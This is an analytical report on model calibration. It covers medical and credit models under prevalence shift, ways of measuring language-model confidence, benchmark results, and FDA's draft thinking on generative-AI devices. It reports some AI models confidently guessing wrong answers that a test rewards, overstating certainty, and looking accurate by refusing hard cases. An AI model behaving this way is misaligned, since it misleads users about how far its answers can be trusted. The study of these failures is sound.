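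The device from the earlier examples has an AUROC of 0.85. Its maker built it where 20% of patients had the disease, and it flags anyone with a displayed risk of 20% or more. A community hospital now uses it for the same purpose, but only 2% of its patients have the disease. Suppose a credit model for small, risky loans has the same statistics and predicts default within a year. The bank refuses anyone with a predicted risk of 20% or more and now extends the model to a region where only 2% of applicants would default.

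If, again, nothing else differs, each model predicts about 145 outcomes per 1,000 people, but only 20 occur. Each model flags about 242 people, of whom 15 have the outcome. The hospital therefore investigates about 227 patients who don't have the disease, and the bank refuses about 227 applicants who would have repaid.

In the table below, "must" refers to law and "should" to guidance, including draft guidance. The bank built its own model and uses it to approve loans, not to calculate capital. The EU columns assume the AI Act's high-risk duties already apply.

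| Question | Device, US | Device, EU | Credit model, US | Credit model, EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What had the user been told? | Directions for use; the label should also give accuracy with intervals and results by site | The maker must state accuracy, intended patients and known circumstances that change accuracy | The bank has its own development data | The bank has its own development data |
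| Who had to notice? | The maker should monitor; no general rule makes the hospital check accuracy | The maker must monitor; the hospital must monitor as the instructions direct | The bank should monitor | The bank must monitor |
| From what data? | Complaints, incident reports and anything hospitals share | The maker's monitoring data; hospitals may supply outcomes | Repayments by accepted borrowers | Repayments by accepted borrowers |
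| Who could recalibrate? | The maker | The maker; a hospital that does so may take on the maker's duties | The bank | The bank |
| Was permission needed? | Probably a new submission, unless a PCCP covers the change | A new assessment, if the change is a substantial modification | No | The bank does its own assessment, if the change is a substantial modification |
| Who had to be informed? | FDA or the maker, after a death or serious injury | The maker and authorities, if the device presents a risk | Nobody outside the bank | The authorities, if the model presents a risk |
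| What followed from doing nothing? | Usually nothing, unless someone traced harm to the device | Possible enforcement, if the device no longer complied or nobody monitored it | Lost business, but probably no supervisory action | Lost business, and possible enforcement if the model no longer complied |

### Changing a device and neglecting it

American regulators control changes to a device more tightly than failure to update it. The maker would have to lower the intercept by about 2.5 and would probably need a new submission first, whereas leaving the device alone requires no paperwork. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance on change plans explains when a modification still needs a submission and includes a decision flowchart. But the flowchart starts from a modification the maker already has in mind, so it doesn't help decide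 when a device needs one. If a maker and FDA can't agree on a plan, FDA may authorise the device once the maker withdraws the plan. The device could then reach hospitals without an agreed way to recalibrate it locally.

Ignoring a problem is riskier for a maker once it knows about it. The maker has 30 days to tell FDA about information "from any source" suggesting that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way likely to do so, according to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*. If the hospital sent the maker its count of 145 predicted cases and 20 actual ones, the maker might have to report the problem if a false alarm could lead to dangerous surgery, but probably not if a false alarm led to a blood test. The hospital has no general duty to make or send such a count.

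Limits on who can change a device can also affect how closely a hospital watches it. UW Health, a large American health system, checks predictive models on its own data, including vendors' models. But *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* explains that UW Health's committee does not necessarily oversee AI in an FDA-approved device if the health system can't modify the model and its performance is well characterised. This saves staff time, but a shift in prevalence makes a locked device's probabilities just as wrong as any other model's.

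The EU's monitoring duties reduce the imbalance between change and neglect, although a maker can still choose indicators that would miss this error.

One good reason to control changes tightly is that a faulty update can reach every customer at once, while miscalibration at one hospital affects only that hospital's patients. This reason is much weaker for a correction at a single site.

An American hospital may be able to work around the problem by changing the device's operating point, the threshold at which it flags a patient. FDA's draft guidance recommends that labels explain when hospitals can configure this threshold and how staff can see the current setting. If the maker allowed this, the hospital could raise the threshold to a displayed risk of 75%, which corresponds to a true risk of 20% among its patients. Flags would fall from 242 to about 10 per 1,000 patients, but the device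 would find only 3 of the 20 cases instead of 15, so doctors might reasonably prefer a lower threshold.

### Who holds the outcomes, and who may change the model?

Banks hold the outcomes and can change their models, but a bank learns only whether the people it accepted repay. Of 1,000 applicants, it accepts about 758. The model predicts about 51 defaults among them, but only about five occur. This gap is a clear warning, but the bank has to wait a year to see it. If only the overall default rate has changed, the same correction applies to everyone, and the bank can estimate it from accepted borrowers alone. But it can't check whether that assumption holds for the people it refused.

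Hospitals often see outcomes mainly for the opposite part of the population, the high-risk patients. If the community hospital gives a confirmatory test only to flagged patients, it learns little about everyone else. The device predicts about 94 cases among the 242 flagged patients and the hospital confirms 15, a gap that is also large enough to reveal the error.

The hospital therefore has the data to notice the problem, but only the maker can change the device, and it may never see that data. Correcting the error precisely would take longer than noticing it, because even if the hospital followed up 2,000 patients a year, it would find only 40 cases.

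Banks' freedom to change their models has exceptions too. A bank that buys a model can adjust its outputs but may not be able to see or change how it works. A European bank needs permission to make material changes to a model that it also uses to calculate its capital requirements. Banks therefore have the most freedom to change models that they built themselves and use only to decide whom to lend to.

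Even then, the bank may have little reason to act quickly, because in this example it turns away good customers but doesn't suffer unexpected losses. Wrongly refused loans are also unlikely to cause the material harm that American supervisors look for, although the Federal Reserve and OCC recognise in SR 26-2 that even a sound model can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it. If the default rate had risen tenfold instead, the bank would be losing money, and both it and its supervisors would have much stronger reasons to act.

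The direction of the error matters in medicine as well. A model moved to a hospital where the disease is ten times as common would miss more patients who need treatment. Some might die or be seriously injured, which could lead to a report to FDA, but only if staff connected the harm with the device.

### Does the AI Act split the information?

The split of information between provider and deployer in the table arises because one organisation builds a model and another uses it, not because of the AI Act. A bank that builds its own credit model is both provider and deployer, so it already has the development data and the outcomes. Information is split between American hospitals and device makers in the same way, without the AI Act. The Act does little to reduce the split, because it gives the maker no right to the hospital's outcome data.

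If the European bank described its model as intended for the original region, extending it to another could change its intended purpose under the Act and call for a new assessment before any recalibration. The American bank is only expected to consider additional analysis. Moving the device to another hospital does not change its intended purpose if the patients are of the kind the maker described.

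### What published comparisons add

Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* reports that the European Banking Authority compared the AI Act with existing financial law on credit scoring. It found that the Act's duties to monitor systems, keep logs and report incidents complement banks' existing duties to manage risk, keep records and report major technology incidents. Neither set of duties would necessarily catch the error in this example. Software that runs normally but predicts seven times too many defaults may not count as a technology incident.

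*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) criticises bank model-risk rules for assuming that a validated model produces stable outputs between reviews. The criticism applies best to systems whose behaviour changes over time. In this example, the credit model hasn't changed, and its predictions are wrong because the borrowers are different. Comparing those predictions with repayments, as the bank guidance already recommends, would reveal the problem, but checking whether the model still works as designed would not.

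Some banking practices may be useful in medicine. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) applies bank-style management of model risk to safety-critical uses, to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable". It draws on British principles under which a bank lists all its models and classifies their risks. A hospital could do the same at little cost and record the disease prevalence each model was built for, if the maker disclosed it. The community hospital would then have known to expect problems before it used the device. A small hospital would find it much harder to copy independent validation by specialist staff.

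Drug safety monitoring is a less useful model for finding miscalibration. *Beyond Training* (2026) considers what regulators could learn about monitoring AI in use from how financial transactions, medicines and aviation are monitored. It takes from medicines the idea of a reporting system run by the regulator and designed to detect rare, severe harms, such as a drug occasionally causing liver failure. Like incident reports on devices, such a system would usually miss miscalibration, which affects many people slightly.

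### Why a duty may not suit another sector

Banks add a margin of conservatism to their default estimates because overestimating defaults makes a bank safer. The same rule can do harm in diagnosis, where a risk estimate that is too high can lead to needless procedures and one that is too low can delay treatment. The device in this example already overestimates risk, so adding a margin would increase its error.

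Requiring lenders to get approval before every recalibration would also be hard to justify. A bank can usually reverse a bad correction to a lending model and limit the financial damage, although applicants refused in the meantime may still suffer. A bad correction to a medical device can cause permanent injuries, so device regulators have a stronger case for reviewing changes in advance, especially changes that affect many hospitals.

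The best interval between checks also differs. Participants in a 2024 discussion described in *Recent Advances, Applications and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health* (2025) considered monthly audits for high-risk clinical systems. Most agreed that monitoring should depend on the type of model and the particular risk of distribution shift. The community hospital would have about 24 predicted cases and three actual ones in a typical month, so a monthly audit would quickly expose the error. Monthly audits would help much less with the credit model because its outcomes take a year to arrive.

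Even at the hospital, monthly audits would miss smaller errors because there are so few cases. The participants also noted that some hospitals have better infrastructure for AI than others. A community hospital with 40 cases a year cannot spread the cost of a validation team the way a large bank can over thousands of loans.

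## Can a general-purpose model report its confidence reliably?

A general-purpose model can report its confidence reliably only for some tasks. The best language models (systems that generate text for many different purposes) give useful confidence figures for short answers that someone can mark right or wrong. But their calibration varies with the task, the model version and its settings, so a good result on one test is weak evidence that the figures will be reliable in another use.

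The medical device in the earlier examples predicts one outcome, so a hospital can compare 145 predicted cases with 20 actual ones. A language model may answer tax questions, summarise medical records and write software, and each task needs its own definition of a correct answer. Its text also comes without a probability, so someone has to choose how to get one.

### Five ways to get a confidence figure

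A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the model's confidence in answer B. For a longer answer, researchers can multiply the probabilities of all its tokens, but the result measures how likely the model was to write those exact words, rather than how likely they are to be true. If a model would write "Paris" 50% of the time and "It's Paris" 45% of the time, neither answer scores above 50%, although the model names Paris 95% of the time.

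*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies often restrict access to these token probabilities. It also cites 2024 research that found that training a model on people's ratings of its answers, a common part of post-training, distorted its internal probabilities.

The simplest alternative is to ask the model for a percentage. Any user can do this, but the percentage is generated text, and the wording of the request can change it. Research from 2023 found that in models trained on human ratings, stated percentages could be better calibrated than token probabilities, though they were still too high. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a worse failure in small models, which reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. The spread of their token probabilities was a much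 better guide to which answers were correct.

Another method is to ask the model the same question several times. Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, so their answers can differ, and if eight answers out of ten agree, the confidence is 80%. This needs only ordinary access but takes ten queries instead of one. It measures consistency, so it fails when a model has learned a common mistake and repeats it every time. It can also make a good model look unsure when a question has many correct answers. For example, a model asked to name a drug that lowers blood pressure could give ten different correct answers.

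Researchers with access to a model's internal calculations can train a probe, a small program that learns which internal patterns accompany mistakes, using questions with known answers. Without that access, they can train a separate estimator that uses only the question and the model's answer. Either may learn signs of error specific to its training questions and do badly on others.

Conformal prediction produces a list of possible answers instead of a single probability. Suppose a bank has 99 customer messages whose correct categories it knows. For each message, it records the probability the model gave to the correct category, then sorts the 99 probabilities from highest to lowest. If the 90th is 15%, the bank lists, for each new message, every category to which the model gives at least 15%. The list will include the correct category at least 90% of the time on average. A single listed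 category suggests that the case is clear, while a list of six suggests that a person should read the message.

The method works with any confidence score, including a stated percentage, so a customer can use it without seeing inside the model. But the guarantee holds only if new messages come from the same population as the 99. It also holds only on average, so the lists could miss the correct category much more often for a rare type of message. Open-ended answers are harder to handle because there is no fixed set of possibilities to list.

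### How to measure calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common summary of how far confidence is from accuracy. Analysts sort answers into groups, or bins, by confidence. In each bin, they take the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers, ignoring its direction. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin × gap in the bin)

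Here is an example with 100 answers.

| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points | 7.5 |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 15 points | 4.5 |
| 55% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 5 points | 1.0 |
| All answers | 100 | 70 | 70% | | 13.0 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 13 points. The gap between average confidence (81%) and accuracy (70%) is smaller, at 11 points, because slight underconfidence in the bottom bin partly cancels the overconfidence elsewhere.

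ECE depends on how analysts draw the bins. If they merged the bottom two, the merged bin would have an average confidence of 67% and an accuracy of 60%, and the ECE would fall to 11 points without any change in the model. A model can also have a low ECE without its confidence being useful. If it reported 70% confidence for every answer here, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could use its confidence to decide which answers to check.

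ffrench-Constant and colleagues therefore prefer the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25% each time scores 0.1875 on average. The Brier score rewards accuracy and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones as well as calibration, so it isn't a pure measure of calibration either.

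### What current models achieve

ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them state a probability with every answer. The questions covered physical puzzles, calculations, exact words from famous books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a Madrid kiosk on a particular day.

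Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with Brier scores of 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing and reporting the true chance of being right. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Nearly all of its stated probabilities were around 25% or above 80%, and it was badly overconfident on the physical puzzles and the book questions.

A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, almost the same as the best models, despite answering only 70.5% of the questions correctly. Stating 70.5% confidence for every answer would have scored 0.208, so the volunteer must have been good at telling which answers were likely to be wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% correctly, and stating that figure for every answer would have scored 0.143. Its stated confidence therefore also helped distinguish right answers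 from wrong ones, though it improved on the constant figure by less than the volunteer's did.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of commercial models, found that they were overconfident on average, and more so on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. A company that measured its model on hard questions and then lowered every confidence figure could therefore make those figures less accurate for customers who mostly ask easy ones. The study also found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gave more nuanced estimates.

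Some of the hardest questions are in Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions. Scale, an AI data company, records the model's stated confidence in each answer and reports a root-mean-square calibration error, which gives large gaps more weight by squaring the gaps before averaging them. In the worked example, this error would be 13.6 points instead of 13.

When *Humanity's Last Exam* was first published in early 2025, the models had calibration errors above 80 points and accuracy below 10%, meaning they were highly confident in answers that were nearly always wrong. Three months later, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* that those two models had much lower errors than their predecessors. A table of Scale's results from May 2026, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, shows how much models had improved by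 then.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 points |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 points |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 points |

By late November 2026, the most accurate model on Scale Labs' leaderboard had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39 points. The runner-up had an accuracy of 46.5% and a calibration error of 20 points. A model's average confidence can't differ from its accuracy by more than its calibration error, so the runner-up's average confidence was at most about 67%, while the leader's could have been as high as 94%. The runner-up might well be the better choice for a user who needs to know when to check an answer.

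These figures probably exaggerate the problem in ordinary use. Contributors could generally submit only questions that several leading models had failed, which selects for questions that mislead models. The answer key also contains mistakes, so some confident correct answers are counted as overconfident. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the test's makers partly replicated the finding.

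Developers' documents may describe honesty in terms other than how reliably a model reports its confidence. In its June 2026 summary of tests of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic calls hallucination, the production of plausible but false statements, "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. This claim is about how often the model is wrong, and a model could make half as many errors while still stating 99% confidence in each of them.

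### Does scoring reward guessing?

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) shows that a model that predicts text well can be expected to produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues accept that some errors arise this way but argue that they persist because most tests reward guessing. Under the usual scoring, a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that even a guess that is very unlikely to be correct therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining.

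Suppose two models can each reliably answer 70 of 100 questions. On the other 30, the first model guesses and gets six right, while the second responds "I don't know." With one point per correct answer, the first scores 76 and the second 70. If three points were deducted for each wrong answer, the first model's 24 mistakes would reduce its score to 4, while the second would still score 70. Under that rule, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

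Kalai and colleagues conclude that the main tests should be scored differently, and that adding more hallucination tests won't be enough. Scale's leaderboard supports their account of the incentives. Scale publishes calibration error and stresses its importance but ranks models by accuracy, so the runner-up gets no credit for its much lower calibration error. But calibration errors have fallen a lot since early 2025 under the same ranking, so developers evidently have other reasons to reduce them, such as customers who dislike confident mistakes. New scoring would probably help, but it doesn't seem to be the only way to improve calibration.

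Tests that reward abstention have given mixed results. AbstentionBench, published in 2025, gives models many kinds of unanswerable questions. According to ffrench-Constant and colleagues, it found that training models to reason can make them worse at abstaining and lead them to state falsehoods confidently. In ConfidenceBench, published in 2026, models recognised when they could only guess. They usually stated 25% confidence on unknowable questions, the right figure for a blind choice among four options, but they were underconfident because they guessed correctly more often than that. The two findings are compatible, because choosing a low number is easier than declining to answer when the instructions ask for an answer.

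### Does calibration carry over?

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score on ConfidenceBench, yet its calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam was 51 points. The two tests use different measures, but a Brier score of 0.103 implies a root-mean-square calibration error of at most 32 points (the square root of 0.103), so the model was much worse calibrated on Humanity's Last Exam. A buyer who had seen only the ConfidenceBench result would have trusted the model's confidence on expert-level questions far too much.

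Training a model to judge its own answers doesn't make its confidence reliable in every domain. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a factual multiple-choice question right. The models' confidence tracked their accuracy on questions similar to the training data. In other domains it tracked only their consistency, meaning how strongly they favoured one answer over the others. A model that always gives the same wrong answer would therefore report high confidence when a user most needs a warning. The models learned to track consistency earlier in training than accuracy, and only the ability to track consistency carried over to other datasets.

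Errors for one language or group of users can disappear in an average, as with the bank's self-employed borrowers. An assistant that states 80% confidence in each of 1,000 answers and gets 800 right looks perfectly calibrated, even if it got only 50 of the 100 non-English questions right. A deployer would find this only by checking each language separately. ConfidenceBench can't be used for this check because all its questions are in English.

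A new version of a model can be worse calibrated than an old one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse on ConfidenceBench than models from Google's previous generation. Calibration can also vary with a model's settings. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high, where lower is better. A deployer who reduced the effort to save money would get somewhat less reliable confidence from the same model.

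### Can a deployer recalibrate through an interface?

A deployer can usually correct the confidence figures without changing the model. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the log odds by a constant called the temperature. For an answer that is either right or wrong, this is logistic recalibration with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 ÷ temperature. At a temperature of 2, a stated confidence of 95% (odds of 19) falls to 81% (odds of about 4.4), while 50% stays at 50%.

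*Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) reports a customer's test of a model called Jev, which sorted messages from a public dataset into 77 categories. Jev was right 97.5% of the time when its confidence was 1.0, but only 44% of the time when its confidence was between 0.6 and 0.7. Rescaling the confidence scores with a single temperature, fitted on 50 messages with known categories, cut the calibration error by a third. The model calls cost less than ten cents in total.

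So an interface is sometimes enough, at least for a task with a fixed list of answers. But two thirds of the error remained, and this was one small test that a software company published on its own blog. Fifty examples also give only a rough estimate of accuracy. If a model got 40 right, the 95% interval would extend about 11 points in each direction. A deployer can collect more examples, but has to pay someone to decide which answers are correct, and legal or medical questions may require an expert.

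Temperature scaling can't correct a stated confidence of 100%, because it divides the log-odds, which are infinite at 100%. A deployer could instead replace each stated figure with the accuracy observed at that figure, so that "100%" becomes, say, 85%. The new figures would be calibrated, but if a model states 100% nearly every time, as many small models do, almost every answer would be marked 85%, which would not help anyone find the mistakes. The deployer would need a different signal, such as agreement among repeated answers.

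The correction also applies to only one task, one group of users and one version of the model, which the provider may replace on its own schedule. A deployer can rerun a fixed set of test questions after each update and refit the correction if the results have changed. This will detect changes in the model, but to detect changes in what users ask, the deployer must also add recent questions to the set.

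### Right once and right every time

Even an accurate figure for single answers can mislead a company that needs a model to get the same task right every day. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, their average fell to 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

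The five models each solved every problem at least once in four tries, so they had the ability to solve them, but they did not do so consistently. Some other models were far less consistent. Across all 18 models, the gap between the share of problems solved at least once and the share solved every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

The researchers chose starting questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once, so the failure rates are higher than they would be for easy questions in general. But nobody would expect a person to fail them, and users have little reason to double-check the answers.

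Kelly and colleagues did not ask the models how confident they were, but their results suggest when agreement among repeated answers would be useful. If a model counts four mugs on one try and five on the next, the disagreement shows that at least one count is wrong. More reasoning is a less dependable remedy, because 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than on text.

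### Long answers and agents

All of these methods work best when an answer is either right or wrong. A long answer contains many claims, and no single probability describes them all. Suppose a model writes a report with 20 factual claims, each with a 95% chance of being true. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole report is correct is 36%. Although both figures are accurate, the reader can't use either to decide which claim to check.

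A separate confidence figure for each claim would be more useful, but a person or another model would have to divide the text into claims and decide which ones matter, since a wrong dose is worse than a wrong date. These figures also miss omissions. A summary of a medical record could state ten true facts with high confidence and leave out an allergy.

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching files, running software and sending emails. If a task takes 20 steps, each step succeeds 97% of the time and any failure ruins the result, the agent will complete the task correctly 54% of the time. Real agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes, which would raise the figure, but one early mistake can also cause several later ones. The confidence of a single step doesn't reflect either effect, so a deployer has to measure success on whole tasks.

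The chance of a serious mistake may also matter more to a customer than the chance of success. For example, an agent might have a 95% chance of booking the right flight and a 2% chance of buying a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day.

For agents, it may be more practical to test whether they stop and ask when they lack information, because an agent that asks at the right moment doesn't need to state a probability. Scale Labs' HiL-Bench scores agents on whether they recognise a gap in their instructions and ask a targeted question about it. In October 2026, the leading model, Muse Wonder 1.0, scored 79.7, and GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3. Agents with these scores still fail to ask in many cases when they should, so a deployer would be wise to require human approval for payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to reverse, however confident the agent is.

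## Which of these duties already reach general-purpose AI?

Device law and the EU's high-risk rules apply to a general-purpose model once a company builds it into a product they cover, such as a diagnostic tool. American bank supervisors left generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content) out of their guidance on model risk. EU, California and New York laws on the models themselves mostly address severe risks, such as help with making biological weapons. None of these laws requires developers to show that ordinary answers given with 90% confidence are correct about 90% of the time.

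### Medical devices with a language model inside

FDA regulates medical devices, not the models inside them, so a company that puts a language model in a device must follow the same general rules as other device makers, including those on directions for use, quality systems, and reporting deaths and malfunctions. FDA cleared one such product, UpDoc, in December 2025, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions. UpDoc's language model handles the conversation, but it runs on top of a fixed protocol and a clinician supervises. Innolitics stresses that FDA did not clear an autonomous AI doctor.

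FDA has not decided what else to ask of these devices. Its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper of 18 August 2026, describes some options and lists 26 questions about them. According to FDA, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, does not communicate what evidence FDA will expect, and leaves open whether FDA has the legal power to adopt the ideas.

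Formal policy could take months or years, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later. In the meantime, FDA made policy case by case, authorising the first change plans (PCCPs) in 2020, before Congress passed section 515C.

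### Sorting devices by risk

The two axes of the paper's risk framework are how independently a function acts and how much harm could result if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists the four positions on the first axis. A function may give information without directing anyone to act, as a heart risk score does; direct action, for example by urging a patient to seek emergency care; act under a clinician's supervision; or act alone.

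Advice about hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low on the second axis, while advice about whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high, even though both are only information. Likewise, FDA sees less risk in a device that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat than in one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

FDA would look at what a device does in practice as well as its label. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an instruction less directive. A chatbot can also start with general information and gradually move to telling a patient what to do, so FDA is considering how to assess whole conversations. The same answer may be riskier when a patient reads it than when a specialist does, because the patient is less able to spot a mistake.

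Neither axis measures how often a device is wrong. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the first axis to the probability of harm in the standard that device makers use for risk management, since harm becomes more likely as oversight decreases. But a device that is wrong in 1% of cases and one that is wrong in 10% could have the same position on both axes. The framework is better understood as a way to decide how much evidence a maker needs, though Covington points out that FDA has not said how much each position would call for.

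### A competency test that includes calibration

Users can type anything into a generative device, and FDA thinks the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test, according to MedTech Dive. The agency is considering a two-stage "competency-based" assessment similar to that for doctors, who sit exams and then practise under supervision because they can't be tested on every case they might see.

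The first stage is benchmarking, in which the maker runs the device through standard tests without patients. The second is clinical confirmation under real or realistic conditions. Both would assess the finished device, not just the underlying model, because prompts, added documents and safety filters can change how the model behaves.

The paper lists ten elements that benchmarks might cover, and makers would use those that suit their device. Element S.3 is "Calibration, uncertainty, clinical deferral". According to Innolitics's summary, a device fails on safety if it shows false confidence about contested or outdated information. S.3 addresses output confidence more directly than anything in FDA's January 2025 draft.

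S.3 seems to use "calibration" in a broad sense that includes admitting doubt and referring a case to a clinician. A device could do well in this sense and still state confidence that doesn't match its accuracy. Suppose it is given 1,000 test questions, expresses doubt about the 100 on which doctors disagree, and answers the other 900 with "high confidence". If 720 of those 900 answers are correct, one in five of its confident answers is wrong, even though it showed no false confidence on the contested questions. A strict calibration test would compare stated confidence with results across all the questions.

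Deferral also needs its own figure, because a device can look accurate by referring the hardest cases to clinicians. FDA's 2025 draft already recommends that makers report how many cases a device rejects, and the same practice would be useful here. Scope maintenance, another element on the list, counts excessive refusal as a failure, so a maker could not get a good result just by making its device refuse difficult questions.

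Two further elements test whether performance holds up when questions are repeated or rephrased or their information is reordered, and whether it holds up across patient groups, including people with different dialects and levels of literacy. These tests could find the inconsistency that Kelly and colleagues measured in general-purpose models, but they don't correct for differences in prevalence. If emergencies are much rarer among real users than in the benchmark, a much larger share of the people the device sends to hospital will not need to go. FDA treats needless escalation as a harm, so this matters for safety as well as cost.

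### Confirming that the device works in practice

Clinical confirmation could reveal such a difference. FDA describes five methods, in increasing order of rigour:

- running the device on past patients' data
- "shadow deployment", in which the device runs alongside live care but staff don't see its outputs
- conversations with actors trained to play patients
- review of real cases by clinicians
- a prospective clinical study

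Shadow deployment is especially useful for calibration because doctors don't see the predictions, which avoids the distortion that arises when they act on them.

Open-ended questions often have no single correct answer. FDA suggests comparing a device's answers with the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or its performance with that of a median clinician. It also asks whether the fair comparison is sometimes with the care a patient would have received without the device, which might be a long wait for a specialist. The choice of comparison can change how good a device looks, but it does not change the device's calibration. A device that is right 80% of the time looks poor compared with an expert panel but good compared with no care.

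Marking thousands of open-ended answers by hand is expensive, and FDA would let another language model do some of it. Like a human expert, that model would have to be independent of both the device maker and the developer of the device's underlying model. Otherwise, the marker and the device may be built on the same model and share its mistakes, and the marker would then accept wrong answers as correct.

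### Monitoring the device and the model underneath

In its paper, FDA asks "whether it is appropriate to accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring afterwards, as quoted in Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). This question could change more for makers than anything else in the paper. The uncertainty concerns a device's overall benefits and risks, and is closer to performance uncertainty than to the confidence of a single answer.

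FDA describes three kinds of monitoring, which WSGR, a law firm, sets out. The weaknesses in the table follow from how each method works.

| Method | Good at detecting | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the benchmark on a schedule and after changes | Changes in the model, prompts or filters | Changes in patients, if the test questions stay the same |
| Having independent clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs | Mistakes that a clinician can see at the time | Rare mistakes, and predictions that later prove wrong |
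| Watching for drift in the patients, the data or the model's components | New kinds of patient or question | Changes in how inputs relate to outcomes, if nobody collects the outcomes |

Reviewing a sample of conversations can easily miss rare errors. If a device makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 conversations, a review of 200 has an 18% chance of including one. Reviewers also can't tell from a conversation whether a patient whose risk the device put at 20% later fell ill.

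The bargain would also need monitoring duties that FDA can enforce. FDA does not generally require a monitoring plan for devices that take the 510(k) route, as most AI devices do. Lenz thinks some of the proposed controls for devices already on sale may need new legal powers. He also says FDA has been reluctant to accept this kind of bargain, even though existing guidance allows it. If FDA authorised devices on weaker evidence and then could not make manufacturers monitor them, patients would be worse off than they are now.

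If a device is built on another company's model, that company can change the model without asking the device maker. Any correction the maker had fitted to the old version's confidence figures might then be wrong. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA is considering a range of responses, from having the maker document the change in its own quality system to requiring FDA's authorisation first. FDA also asks how makers should detect such changes and what contracts and technical controls could help. For instance, a contract might let the maker stay on a fixed version of the model for a year. In 2024, Innolitics proposed that a maker repeat a performance test every night to catch changes the supplier had not announced.

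PCCPs are hard to apply to general-purpose AI, because a device maker cannot describe a model that its supplier has yet to build. The maker could instead specify a test that any new version must pass, including a limit on calibration error. FDA's existing guidance focuses on changes that a maker can describe, so FDA would have to decide whether a plan based mainly on a test is specific enough.

### A confidential file on the underlying model

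Device makers often know little about how a supplier trained and tested its model. FDA therefore suggests a "Foundation Model Device Master File", which the model's developer could submit in confidence. A device maker could refer to the file in its own submission with the developer's permission, and FDA's reviewers could consult it.

The file could describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known limitations and failure modes, its results on health benchmarks and for subgroups, and the developer's commitment to announce updates. Neither Hall Render nor Innolitics mentions calibration in its summary of the file, although a developer could report it with the benchmark results. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its own product was safe and effective.

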